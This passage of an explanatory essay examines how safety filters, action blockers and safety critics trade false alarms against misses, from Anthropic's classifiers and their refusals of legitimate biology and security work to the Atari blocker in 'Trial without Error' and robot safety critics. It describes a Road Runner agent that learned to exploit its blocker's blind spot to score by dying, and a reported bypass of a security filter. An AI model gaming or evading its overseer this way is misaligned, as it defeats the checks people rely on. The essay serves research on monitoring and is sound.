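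The last column counts successful methods, each of which may have taken thousands of queries to develop, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is the share of individual harmful requests that got through. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they tested their improved filter on 5,681 attacks of kinds absent from its training data. Claude refused 14% of the test attacks without the filter and over 95% with it. Programs generated these attacks from ten questions, and the researchers kept only those that worked on an unprotected model. Real attackers may ask different questions and use different methods.

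Both papers therefore measure false alarms on one population and misses on another. Redwood Research could measure both error rates on the same 100,033 story snippets because 2.4% of them described injuries. Real attacks are presumably much rarer in Anthropic's traffic, and nobody has labelled them all.

The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it gives only an upper limit for the false-alarm rate. Suppose a system refuses 500 of a million queries and catches 95% of attacks. If the traffic contains 20 attacks, 19 of the refusals are correct, the precision is about 4%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.048%. If it contains 400 attacks, 380 of the refusals are correct, the precision is 76%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.012%. The published figures are compatible with either case, and also with a much higher miss rate in real use, since a few dozen more misses would hardly change the number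 of refusals.

### Biologists and security workers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, which also covered cybersecurity. When a filter stops a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that the filters divert most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have had requests diverted far more often than the average user.

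Outside tests found the same contrast. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The 5% figure is the share of all sessions in which a filter stops anything, rightly or wrongly, so it can't predict how often the filters interrupt security work. A practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief took it for a false-alarm rate and found that the filters stopped legitimate security prompts far more often than that.

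Some of this caution was deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters stop to miss fewer harmful ones, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin then seems to have grown further. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the security filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic lists debugging among the uses the filter is not supposed to block.

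For biology, Anthropic revised the written rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training text from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. It says the new classifier still "generally" reacts to harmful requests and to research with both good and dangerous uses, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so the size of any increase in misses is unknown. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

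The security filters on a later model, Fable 5.1, intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents this as a reduction in false alarms, but part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, rather than from fewer mistakes by the filters. According to Anthropic, the filters are still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

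Anthropic also offers different filters to different users. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, security professionals whose work the filters interrupt can apply for verified access, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. This makes sense if vetting lowers the base rate of harmful requests, because the same request is then less likely to be harmful when it comes from a vetted user.

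## An Atari action blocker trained on an early agent's moves

Anthropic's filters check what users and a finished chatbot write. A safety filter can also check the actions of a program that is still learning, but the filter's inputs then change as the program improves. In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a program that plays a video game) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. It starts by acting almost at random and often needs millions of steps to learn to act well. Without prior knowledge, it can learn that an action is disastrous only by trying it, which would be dangerous if the agent were driving a real car.

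Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent such disasters in three Atari games:

1. A new agent starts playing a slowed-down game. For about 4.5 hours a person watches every frame, replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one, and gives the agent a penalty for choosing it.
2. A neural network, the blocker, learns to predict which actions the person blocked.
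3. The blocker takes over, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers chose a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it is moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it is shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it is losing a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote touches the agent. The agent can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the blocker only has to recognise immediate danger.

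The blocker stays in place permanently because agents forget what they have learned. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents without blocking their actions, giving them a large penalty for each catastrophe, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after mastering Pong, an agent tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 100 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices.

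### Raising the threshold until the agent could learn

Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses and could tolerate false alarms, since an agent can usually do something else when the blocker stops a harmless action. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Redwood Research later chose its threshold in a similar way, by how much it could filter without spoiling the stories. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders's team also gave the catastrophic and safe examples equal total weight, which makes a blocker more cautious in the same way as training on a sample that is half harmful examples.

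Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

### A new way to die in Road Runner

The figure of 0.0001 comes from a corrected blocker. An earlier version worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The agent had found that it could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second one. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent then learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote.

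The blocker's training set contained 20,000 labelled frames, all from the agent's early play. By the time of the failure, the agent had played 800 times as many frames. Early in training, an agent has little reason to wait in the top corner, so the training set probably contained few or no frames of this, and the blocker had to extrapolate.

A blocker's miss rate can also rise as the agent learns. Suppose a blocker catches 99% of the fatal moves that a new agent tries. The agent is penalized for each caught move, so it gradually stops making those moves. The other 1% bring no penalty from the blocker, and in Road Runner they can earn extra points. If the agent keeps repeating them, the blocker will miss almost every fatal move it attempts. The miss rate will have risen from 1% to nearly 100% with no change to the blocker or its threshold. Unlike Redwood's contractors, who looked for misses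 on purpose, this agent found them by pursuing a high score.

Besides sampling, wrong labels seem to explain much of the blocker's failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the existing labels, then retrained the blocker without collecting any new frames. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. The researchers still considered the training set too small for a game with so many ways to die.

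### Why the Pong blocker held up

The Pong blocker, trained on one agent's moves, also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs and learning methods. One of these agents had trained on a version of Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone.

This is probably because Pong offers only one way to cause a catastrophe. Any agent that causes one has to move its paddle through the same few positions near the bottom of the screen, and the early agent went there often, so the labelled set covered nearly everything the blocker needed to recognise. In Road Runner, the Coyote can catch the agent in many places that look different. The Pong test was also somewhat easier than it sounds. The agent had learned to seek that zone before it encountered the blocker, and ordinary Pong gives no points for going there, so it had less reason than the Road Runner agent to search for the blocker's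 mistakes.

In Space Invaders, the person's interventions narrowed the range of training examples. The agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier's edge, where it avoided further penalties. It then went many games without passing under the middle or right barrier. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours of labelling. They instead started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, to cover the positions slightly more evenly.

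### The cost of rare catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as follows:

human time = seconds per label × (observations ÷ catastrophes among them) × catastrophes needed

The middle term is the inverse of the base rate. The table applies the formula to Pong, first with the paper's new agent and then with an agent that has already learned to avoid the zone.

| Agent | Seconds per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Human time |
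|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Already careful | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |

The 111 days assume someone watches without a break. People can't label much faster than one observation every 0.1 seconds, and even at that speed the second agent would need two weeks of labeling. King and Zeng could save most of their costs by keeping only a few peaceful pairs of countries, because they already knew which pairs were at war. With the Atari blocker, nobody knows which actions are catastrophic until a person checks them, and a person has to check every action to prevent the harm.

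Some catastrophes also take a long time to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to see all the relevant rooms. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years.

Labelled catastrophes therefore take the least effort to collect from an early agent, but that agent is also the least similar to the one the blocker will eventually oversee.

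### Labelling again as the agent changes

For the shift in the agent's behaviour, Saunders and colleagues propose further periods of human oversight, in which a person labels what the agent does now. They did not test this. The idea closely resembles DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed for programs that learn by copying an expert:

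1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The program performs the task itself, which takes it into situations that the expert never got into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the correct action.
4. The program retrains on all the data so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Without the later rounds, errors can multiply. Suppose a task has T steps and a program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. One error can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the program may err at every remaining step. Each step therefore has a chance ε of starting up to T errors, which gives up to T²ε errors on average. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is 10 errors. A program that errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself makes only Tε errors on average, or 0.1. Ross and colleagues proved that enough rounds of DAgger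 produce a program close to this second case, if some program of the chosen type can fit all the collected data well.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. Training the program on extra laps by the expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled frames each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right in front of one. Later rounds of DAgger included that situation and taught the program to get out of it.

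An action blocker has the same problem when its labels come from the agent's early play, and the natural fix is to label the current agent's actions too. But the second round would take far more labeling than the first, because by then the agent rarely attempts a catastrophe. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly, because it covers average error, while Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophes at all, and because their agent keeps learning between rounds.

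*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) had already combined DAgger with a kind of safety filter. In a racing simulator, the filter predicts when a learning driver's steering will differ too much from a reference driver's, and the reference driver then takes over. Only the flagged situations are added to the training set, and the filter is retrained every round to suit the latest driver. After three rounds, the learner could complete its test laps alone. This method needs fewer labels, but situations that the filter wrongly passes are never labeled, as also happens when moderators review only what their filter flags.

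### Later blockers

Saunders and colleagues used small networks and the game-playing agents of 2017, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later researchers tested several parts of the scheme.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared two sources of labels in a small grid world where the agent must stay out of the water. One agent learned by trial and error, and the other planned its moves with a learned model of the game. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

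| Labelled steps | Planner's moves: false alarms | Planner's moves: misses | Trial-and-error moves: false alarms | Trial-and-error moves: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 0% | 81% | 2% |
| 750 | 22% | 8% | 88% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

The source of the labels mostly affected false alarms. Prakash and colleagues think the planner supplied a better range of situations, but they don't specify whether both blockers were tested on the same data. Low miss rates in the test did not guarantee safety in use. With a blocker trained on 1,000 steps, the trial-and-error agent still entered the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 without one. A shift in the agent's behaviour could explain this, though the researchers did not check.

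Blockers can become too cautious in new surroundings as well. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on some small grids containing lava and tested them on others. A blocker reduced deaths, but among agents trained on more than 100 grids, those with a blocker reached the goal less often than those without. The researchers suspect that false alarms were the cause, since a game ended whenever the blocker rejected every possible move.

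In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their agents close to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agents kept hitting it. They did this to reduce labelling effort, and both steps raise the base rate of collisions. The labels were simple and took about 0.1 seconds each, and three to five hours of oversight were enough for each task.

Other systems let the overseer learn along with the agent. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug. A person had to control 18.84% of the training steps with an earlier system, whose rules for stepping in stay fixed while the robot learns, but only 0.77% with the new system, which keeps updating its decisions. The new system regularly lets the robot work unaided to test its current ability. It also has a scripted routine for recovering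 from mistakes, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The study measured human effort and task success but not catastrophes.

The same shift affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. As the chatbot learns, its answers become less like those the reward model trained on, and the scores can become unreliable, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a move towards updating the chatbot and reward model together.

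The closest current equivalents of the Atari blocker are classifiers that check the actions of programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that replaces requests for the user's permission and is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, built its classifier from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled examples. The worst actions were too rare in those sessions, so the company added synthetic examples, such as an agent reading secrets. Newer agents may act differently from those in the sessions, and the classifier would then need new examples.

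*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that needs no labels. It runs the game's emulator ahead from the current position and blocks any move that could lead to an unsafe state within a few steps. Looking three steps ahead fixed every simple safety problem found in the agents. Such a filter can't miss a danger because its training examples left it out, but it needs an exact simulator, which is rarely available outside games.

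A blocker that looks only a few steps ahead can't prevent a failure that became unavoidable much earlier. Xu and colleagues tested their own version of the 2017 scheme on a sliding puck that had to avoid an obstacle. It worked when the puck could stop at once, but not when it needed about a dozen steps to brake, because the blocker reacted too late to prevent a collision. Their alternative uses a learned model of the game to predict the next several steps, and it avoided nearly all collisions in both cases. Safety critics address the same problem by directly estimating how likely an action is to lead to failure later.

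## Safety critics for robots: whose behaviour supplies the data

When a walking robot falls, the cause is often a badly placed foot several steps earlier. Whether a bad step leads to a fall also depends on what the robot does next, so a safety critic's false alarms and misses depend on which program controlled the robot when the training data were recorded. That could be an early, clumsy version of the robot's control program, the current version, or a separate program designed only to keep the robot safe.

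### How a critic learns about later failures

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained safety critics for three simulated tasks: crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The builders supply only a test for failure, such as whether the robot has fallen or dropped the cube, and don't have to label individual actions.

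The critic learns from records of a state s, the action a that the robot took there, the next state s′ and the next action a′. For each record, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

- I(s) is 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 otherwise. In a failed state the target is therefore 1, and the rest of the formula disappears because the run is over.
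- Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own current estimate for the next step. Through this term, a failure raises the estimate for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on over many updates.
- γ is a discount between 0 and 1, which shrinks the estimate for each step that separates the action from the failure.

By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7. With these settings, an action that makes failure certain six steps later gets an estimate of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the filter rejects it. At seven steps, the estimate falls to about 0.08 and the filter allows the action. The discount therefore affects the filter's caution as much as the threshold does, and the researchers tuned both.

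### One careful step, two estimates

Suppose a robot can be in three states: on the ground, on a ledge, or fallen. A careful step up always takes it from the ground to the ledge. On the ledge it can run, with a 50% chance of falling, or creep, with a 5% chance. If it doesn't fall, it crosses the ledge and the episode ends. We set the discount to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Running on the ledge then gets an estimate of 0.5, and creeping gets 0.05. For the step up, I(s) is 0, so the target is the estimate for whatever the robot does next. The table shows the estimate for the step for different mixtures of running and creeping in the records.

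| Recorded crossings in which the robot ran | Estimate for the careful step up | With a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | Rejected |
| Half | 0.275 | Rejected |
| One in ten | 0.095 | Allowed |
| None | 0.05 | Allowed |

The step is equally careful in every row. If the robot has learned to creep but half the records come from an earlier version that ran, the critic overestimates the step's risk, and rejecting the step is a false alarm. The opposite mismatch produces misses. If the current policy always runs, a critic trained on a robot that creeps would give the step a risk of 0.05 when the true risk is 0.5.

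The filter also affects what the robot does next. It rejects running on the ledge, so a robot with the filter on has to creep, and the correct estimate for the step up is 0.05. But if the critic starts with an estimate of 0.275, the filter keeps the robot on the ground, where it never produces the records that would correct that estimate. Courts face the same selective labels problem with defendants they keep in jail.

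### Training on recent, filtered behaviour

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), has two phases. The robot first learns an easier version of the task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns the harder version while the critic filters its actions.

In the first phase, the policy learns from a large store of everything the robot has done since the start. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a critic trained on the same store could be too pessimistic, because the store includes the robot's early, nearly random behaviour, in which a reckless action may follow even a cautious one. They therefore trained the critic on a second, smaller store of runs by the latest policy, with the critic already filtering its actions.

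Such runs contain few dangerous situations, but training the critic requires examples of danger. During the first phase, the robot therefore favours actions with estimates just below the threshold. OpenAI's moderation team similarly chose texts with scores near 0.5 for labelling, but those texts came from both sides of the threshold. Because the robot mostly tries actions that the critic accepts, its data reveal misses better than false alarms.

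The researchers compared the four-legged robot with and without this extra training on recent behaviour. With it, the robot fell less often on average during the first phase, and its failure rate was steadier. In the second phase it earned significantly more reward, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. Less caution alone should have caused more falls, so the recent data probably also helped the critic tell safe actions from dangerous ones. But the comparison covers only one simulated robot, and the researchers describe the effects only in words and a graph.

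The explanation is also less certain than the ledge example suggests. The program draws the next action a′ in the target from the current policy, not from the record, so what an early policy did next has no direct effect on the target. Old records could still do harm by making the network train on situations that the robot no longer gets into, at the expense of those it does. The program also draws a′ without the filter, because the early critic rejected most safe actions. This keeps the estimates somewhat pessimistic, since they include risky actions that the filter would have stopped.

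In the second phase, the robot with SQRL fell into the lava in 1% of runs. The four-legged robot, which learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to walk at 0.4, fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without a critic. In the cube task, SQRL led to the fewest drops of any method tested, but a robot without a critic turned the cube better. Srinivasan and colleagues think the filter was too cautious in this task. The second phase required larger turns than the first, so the critic may have had to extrapolate. The researchers' proof that the method limits failures assumes a perfect critic and first-phase data that cover every state and action in the second phase.

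### Pessimism on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made their critic overestimate the probability of failure. Their robot learns the task and the critic together, with no separate phase in which failures are harmless. They wanted to limit failures from the start, so they accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

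Ordinary training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the target. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add another quantity to be minimised:

α × (average Q for the recorded actions − average Q for the actions the current policy would choose)

This pushes estimates down for actions in the records and up for actions that the current policy prefers. If the policy behaves exactly as in the records, the two averages cancel. The effect on a single action is easiest to see if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives:

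Q = ordinary target + α × (π ÷ β − 1)

Here π is the probability that the current policy chooses the action in that state, and β is the action's share of the records for that state. Suppose α is 0.1 and the ordinary target is 0.05. If the policy chooses the action 60% of the time but the action makes up 20% of the records, the estimate rises to 0.25. If those figures are 10% and 50%, the estimate falls to −0.03.

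The extra caution therefore applies to actions that the policy has begun to favour but has rarely tried. This is sensible, since a learning agent can come to favour an action because the filter misses it, as the Road Runner agent did. By contrast, the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues tried to remove came from outdated behaviour and could also affect well-tested actions.

The filter can draw 100 actions from the policy. It takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold is proportional to the permitted failure rate minus the failure rate in the previous round of training, so the filter becomes stricter after a round with more failures.

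In five simulated tasks, this method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Lowering the permitted failure rate reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a permitted rate of zero, there were quite a few failures at first, because the critic had not yet learned enough to recognise danger. A rival method that measured uncertainty with several critics also reached almost no failures, but later. The main comparisons don't remove the pessimism term alone, so they can't show how much it contributed.

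The choice of data can also make a critic pessimistic. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) first trained a critic for a new robot on logs from robots that moved differently, for example because of a failed motor. Most of the logs recorded failures, so the critic began too pessimistic. They consider this useful because the critic prevents failures early on, then becomes less cautious as it trains on the new robot's own behaviour. The method reduced the number of failures by up to half in new simulated environments.

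### A critic that had seen only the safe policy

Data from a very safe policy cause a different problem. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its task policy learned from 215 human demonstrations. Some deliberately showed the arm grasping the bag at the wrong end, which can cause a spill. A separate fallback policy learned only to avoid spills. Both policies can run in a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action, so the critic can learn from predicted spills.

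Earlier methods trained the critic on the fallback policy's behaviour. This data is relevant because the critic should estimate how safe the robot would be if the fallback policy took over after any given action. But a filter has to score the task policy's actions, which the fallback policy rarely takes. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic would have almost no data on what happens when the arm lifts or drags it. Srinivasan and colleagues were worried about what happened after a recorded action, whereas here the relevant actions were missing from the records.

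Nakamura and colleagues therefore started half of the imagined runs with the task policy and the other half with the fallback policy. In each half, the next action in the critic's target comes from the same policy as the current action, so the critic's scores for the task policy's actions partly reflect what that policy does afterwards, including any mistakes.

Nakamura and colleagues also changed the test for failure. A classifier trained on camera images that people have labelled as showing a spill or not jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the last moment. A critic trained on this classifier's output gives similar scores to actions that bring the robot closer to a spill and actions that don't. They added a penalty for steep changes in the classifier's score, which makes it fall gradually as the robot approaches a spill and requires no extra labels.

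The third change was to the filter. The older type switches to the fallback policy whenever the task policy's action scores too low. The new one compares thousands of possible actions and takes the one closest to the task policy's choice that is safe enough. An action qualifies if its score is at least a set share of the fallback action's score, such as 85%. (The actual rule subtracts a small safety margin from both scores.)

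The table shows results from 60 attempts per method, 20 from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Failure score | Spilled | Never lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to fallback | Gradual | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest safe action | Abrupt | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest safe action | Gradual | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The full method more than doubled the success rate, but this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of mixing in task data. The switching filter used the same critic as the full method, trained on the mixed data. The critic in the version with the abrupt score was presumably trained on mixed data too, since the researchers describe the score as the only difference. The improvement required both the gradual score and the new filter.

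Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of the mixed data separately. The arm already held the closed end of the bag and followed a fixed upward movement that always caused a spill without a filter. A critic trained without task data allowed erratic movements, and the arm spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. With the mixed data, the arm spilled them less often, and the filter made it slide the bag along the table. Both critics used the gradual score, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data. But it covers only one movement, and the published graph shows ten runs per method, so 20% would be two spills.

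The attempts in which the arm never lifted the bag are not necessarily false alarms either. From the starting arrangement in which the task policy was already safe, every filter let it succeed every time. Nearly all these stalls happened where the task policy would have spilled the sweets. The filters were mostly right to intervene there, but the weaker ones could not find another way to lift the bag.

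### Keeping old failures in the training data

A critic trained only on recent behaviour may run out of failures to learn from as the robot improves. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, were concerned that the critic would then forget earlier kinds of failure. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a fixed number of steps. They stored moments followed by a fall within that time separately from safe moments, and drew 80% of every training batch from the unsafe store and 20% from the safe one.

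Because this selection depends on the label, the base-rate formula fits it better than it fits OpenAI's active learning. Suppose 2% of moments in use precede a fall. The odds of a fall are then 4 in training and 1/49 in use, so the critic would overstate the odds by a factor of almost 200, and a predicted fall probability of 50% would mean a real probability of about 0.5%. These figures are approximate because the unsafe store also holds falls by older policies and the training has other objectives besides matching the labels. As the robot improves and falls become rarer, the ratio of unsafe to safe examples in training stays the same, so a given score corresponds to a smaller real risk. Unless the threshold is changed, the filter would become more cautious relative to that risk.

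Old failures seem to be useful here, although Srinivasan and colleagues found old behaviour misleading. One reason may be that Ju and colleagues look only a short way ahead. A horizon of half a second, or 25 steps, gave the best balance in their tests. Even a better policy can do little to prevent a fall in that time. With a horizon of 50 steps, the critic tended to be too cautious and intervened more often. The researchers attribute this to training being more difficult, but the labels would also depend more on what the policy did later.

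They compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls, while pushing the robot at random.

| Ground | Predictor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Ju and colleagues | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| Uneven | Ju and colleagues | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

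The new critic had fewer misses and more false alarms, as expected from a training set with 80% unsafe examples. But the two predictors also label examples differently, and the new one combines five networks and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. Ju and colleagues don't report a test with a different ratio of safe to unsafe examples. The error rates are also doubtful, because the published accuracy of both predictors is only 55% to 62%, too low for error rates like these.

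### How often a trained critic is wrong

Some robots learn only from existing records, without trying anything themselves. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, trained a critic this way for a method called FOCAL. The critic estimates whether any policy could still avoid breaking a safety rule, such as a speed limit or the edge of a permitted area. At each step, the robot's policy proposes 16 actions. The robot discards those the critic rates as dangerous and takes the one with the highest expected reward among the rest. If the critic rates all 16 as dangerous, the robot takes the one rated least dangerous.

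The researchers checked the critic by looking at whether any violation occurred in the rest of the run. Like Ju and colleagues, they call misses "false positives", because "positive" here means safe. The last two columns below are approximations calculated from the published rates.

| Simulated task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Steps followed by a violation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
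| Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% | 13% | 26% |
| Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% | 16% | 44% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% | 26% | 47% |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | – | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | – | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |

Both error rates are high, but the misses are harder to interpret than the false alarms. If the critic predicts that a violation is unavoidable and none happens, the prediction was wrong, unless the robot was lucky. If it predicts that a violation is avoidable and one happens, the prediction may still have been right, because the policy may have made a mistake later. On the ledge, for example, the critic would be counted as wrong for approving a careful step if the robot then ran and fell. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the errors reflect both the critic and the policy's later actions.

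The rates also describe only the actions the robot took. A false alarm in this table means the critic rated all 16 proposals as dangerous and no violation followed. The table doesn't count harmless proposals that the policy discarded while another one passed, so the critic's false-alarm rate over all proposals could be quite different. The benchmark allows a certain average amount of violation per run, and FOCAL stayed within its limits on every task despite the misses.

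Keswani and colleagues also retrained the system on only the 20% of recorded runs with the fewest or mildest violations. The robots still had no violations in three speed-limit tasks, but they usually earned less reward. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best runs in the original data, one robot's reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and another's from 0.81 to 0.46, while a third's hardly changed (0.95 to 0.94). This could mean that a critic trained on few examples near the speed limit becomes too cautious. However, runs with few violations also tend to be slow, and the policy learns partly by imitating its data, so the robots could have become slower even with a perfect critic.

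## Classifiers trained evenly across all states, then on their own misses

A safety critic learns from the states its robot visits, in reality or in simulation, and may be unreliable in the rest. Engineers with an exact model of a machine can instead pick any state, such as a drone tumbling 60 metres above the ground, and calculate whether it leads to a crash. Labelling a state this way takes only computing time, so they can spread training examples evenly across all possible states.

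*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) did this for six simulated systems, including a pendulum balanced on a cart, a car's cruise control and a helicopter. Its classifier predicts whether the system could go from a given state to an unsafe one within a time limit. For the pendulum, unsafe means leaning more than 45 degrees from the vertical. Each prediction takes about a millisecond, which is fast enough to monitor a machine while it runs.

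If a state has only one possible future, a simulator supplies the label. If it has several, as in the cruise control system, a model checker (a program that reasons about all possible paths at once) tries to prove that no path leads to an unsafe state. If that fails, it tries to prove that the state is dangerous. The researchers planned to label a state dangerous if both proofs failed, but one of the proofs always succeeded. The labels describe a machine together with its controller, so a new controller would need new labels.

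### Three ways to draw states

Phan and colleagues drew their states in three ways:

- Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance.
- Balanced sampling takes equal numbers of safe and dangerous states. Because dangerous states can be rare, the researchers start from unsafe states and run the system backwards in time to find states that lead there.
- Trajectory-based sampling runs the system from its normal starting states and draws from the states it passes through. This is a simulated form of on-distribution sampling.

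The table compares the first two for a small neural network trained on 20,000 states. It shows the number of errors on 10,000 test states sampled the same way.

| System | Uniform: misses | Uniform: false alarms | Balanced: misses | Balanced: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Nerve cell | 10 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Cruise control | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Quadcopter | 10 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
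| Engine | 128 | 204 | 86 | 194 |
| Helicopter | 84 | 67 | 79 | 97 |

Half the states in a balanced test set are dangerous, which puts the engine classifier's miss rate on that set at about 1.7% and its false-alarm rate at 3.9%. The rates for the uniform sets can't be calculated because Phan and colleagues don't report what share of the states in them are dangerous.

With balanced sampling, misses fell in four systems and false alarms rose in four, as expected from training on more dangerous states. But most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Phan and colleagues also changed the test sets to match the training sets, which is probably why they saw no clear winner.

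They also trained classifiers on 10,000 visited states mixed with 10,000 uniform or balanced ones, then tested them on visited states alone. With the uniform mixture, the engine classifier made no errors and the cruise-control classifier made 86 in 10,000, compared with 5 in the uniform test. The published results don't divide these errors into false alarms and misses. If nearly all the visited engine states were safe, a classifier that never raised an alarm would also have scored close to 100%. The researchers didn't run this test on a classifier trained only on uniform states, so it remains unknown how training evenly across all states affects errors in use.

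### Searching for misses

In a second stage, Phan and colleagues trained the classifier on its own misses:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its most promising candidates, searches for states where the classifier's score is far from the true label.
2. The search finds both misses and false alarms. The researchers keep only the misses.
3. They train the classifier further on these states.
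4. The search starts again on the new classifier. The process ends when it finds no more misses.

Redwood's contractors also looked for misses, but people had to judge whether each example described an injury. Here the simulator settles every label.

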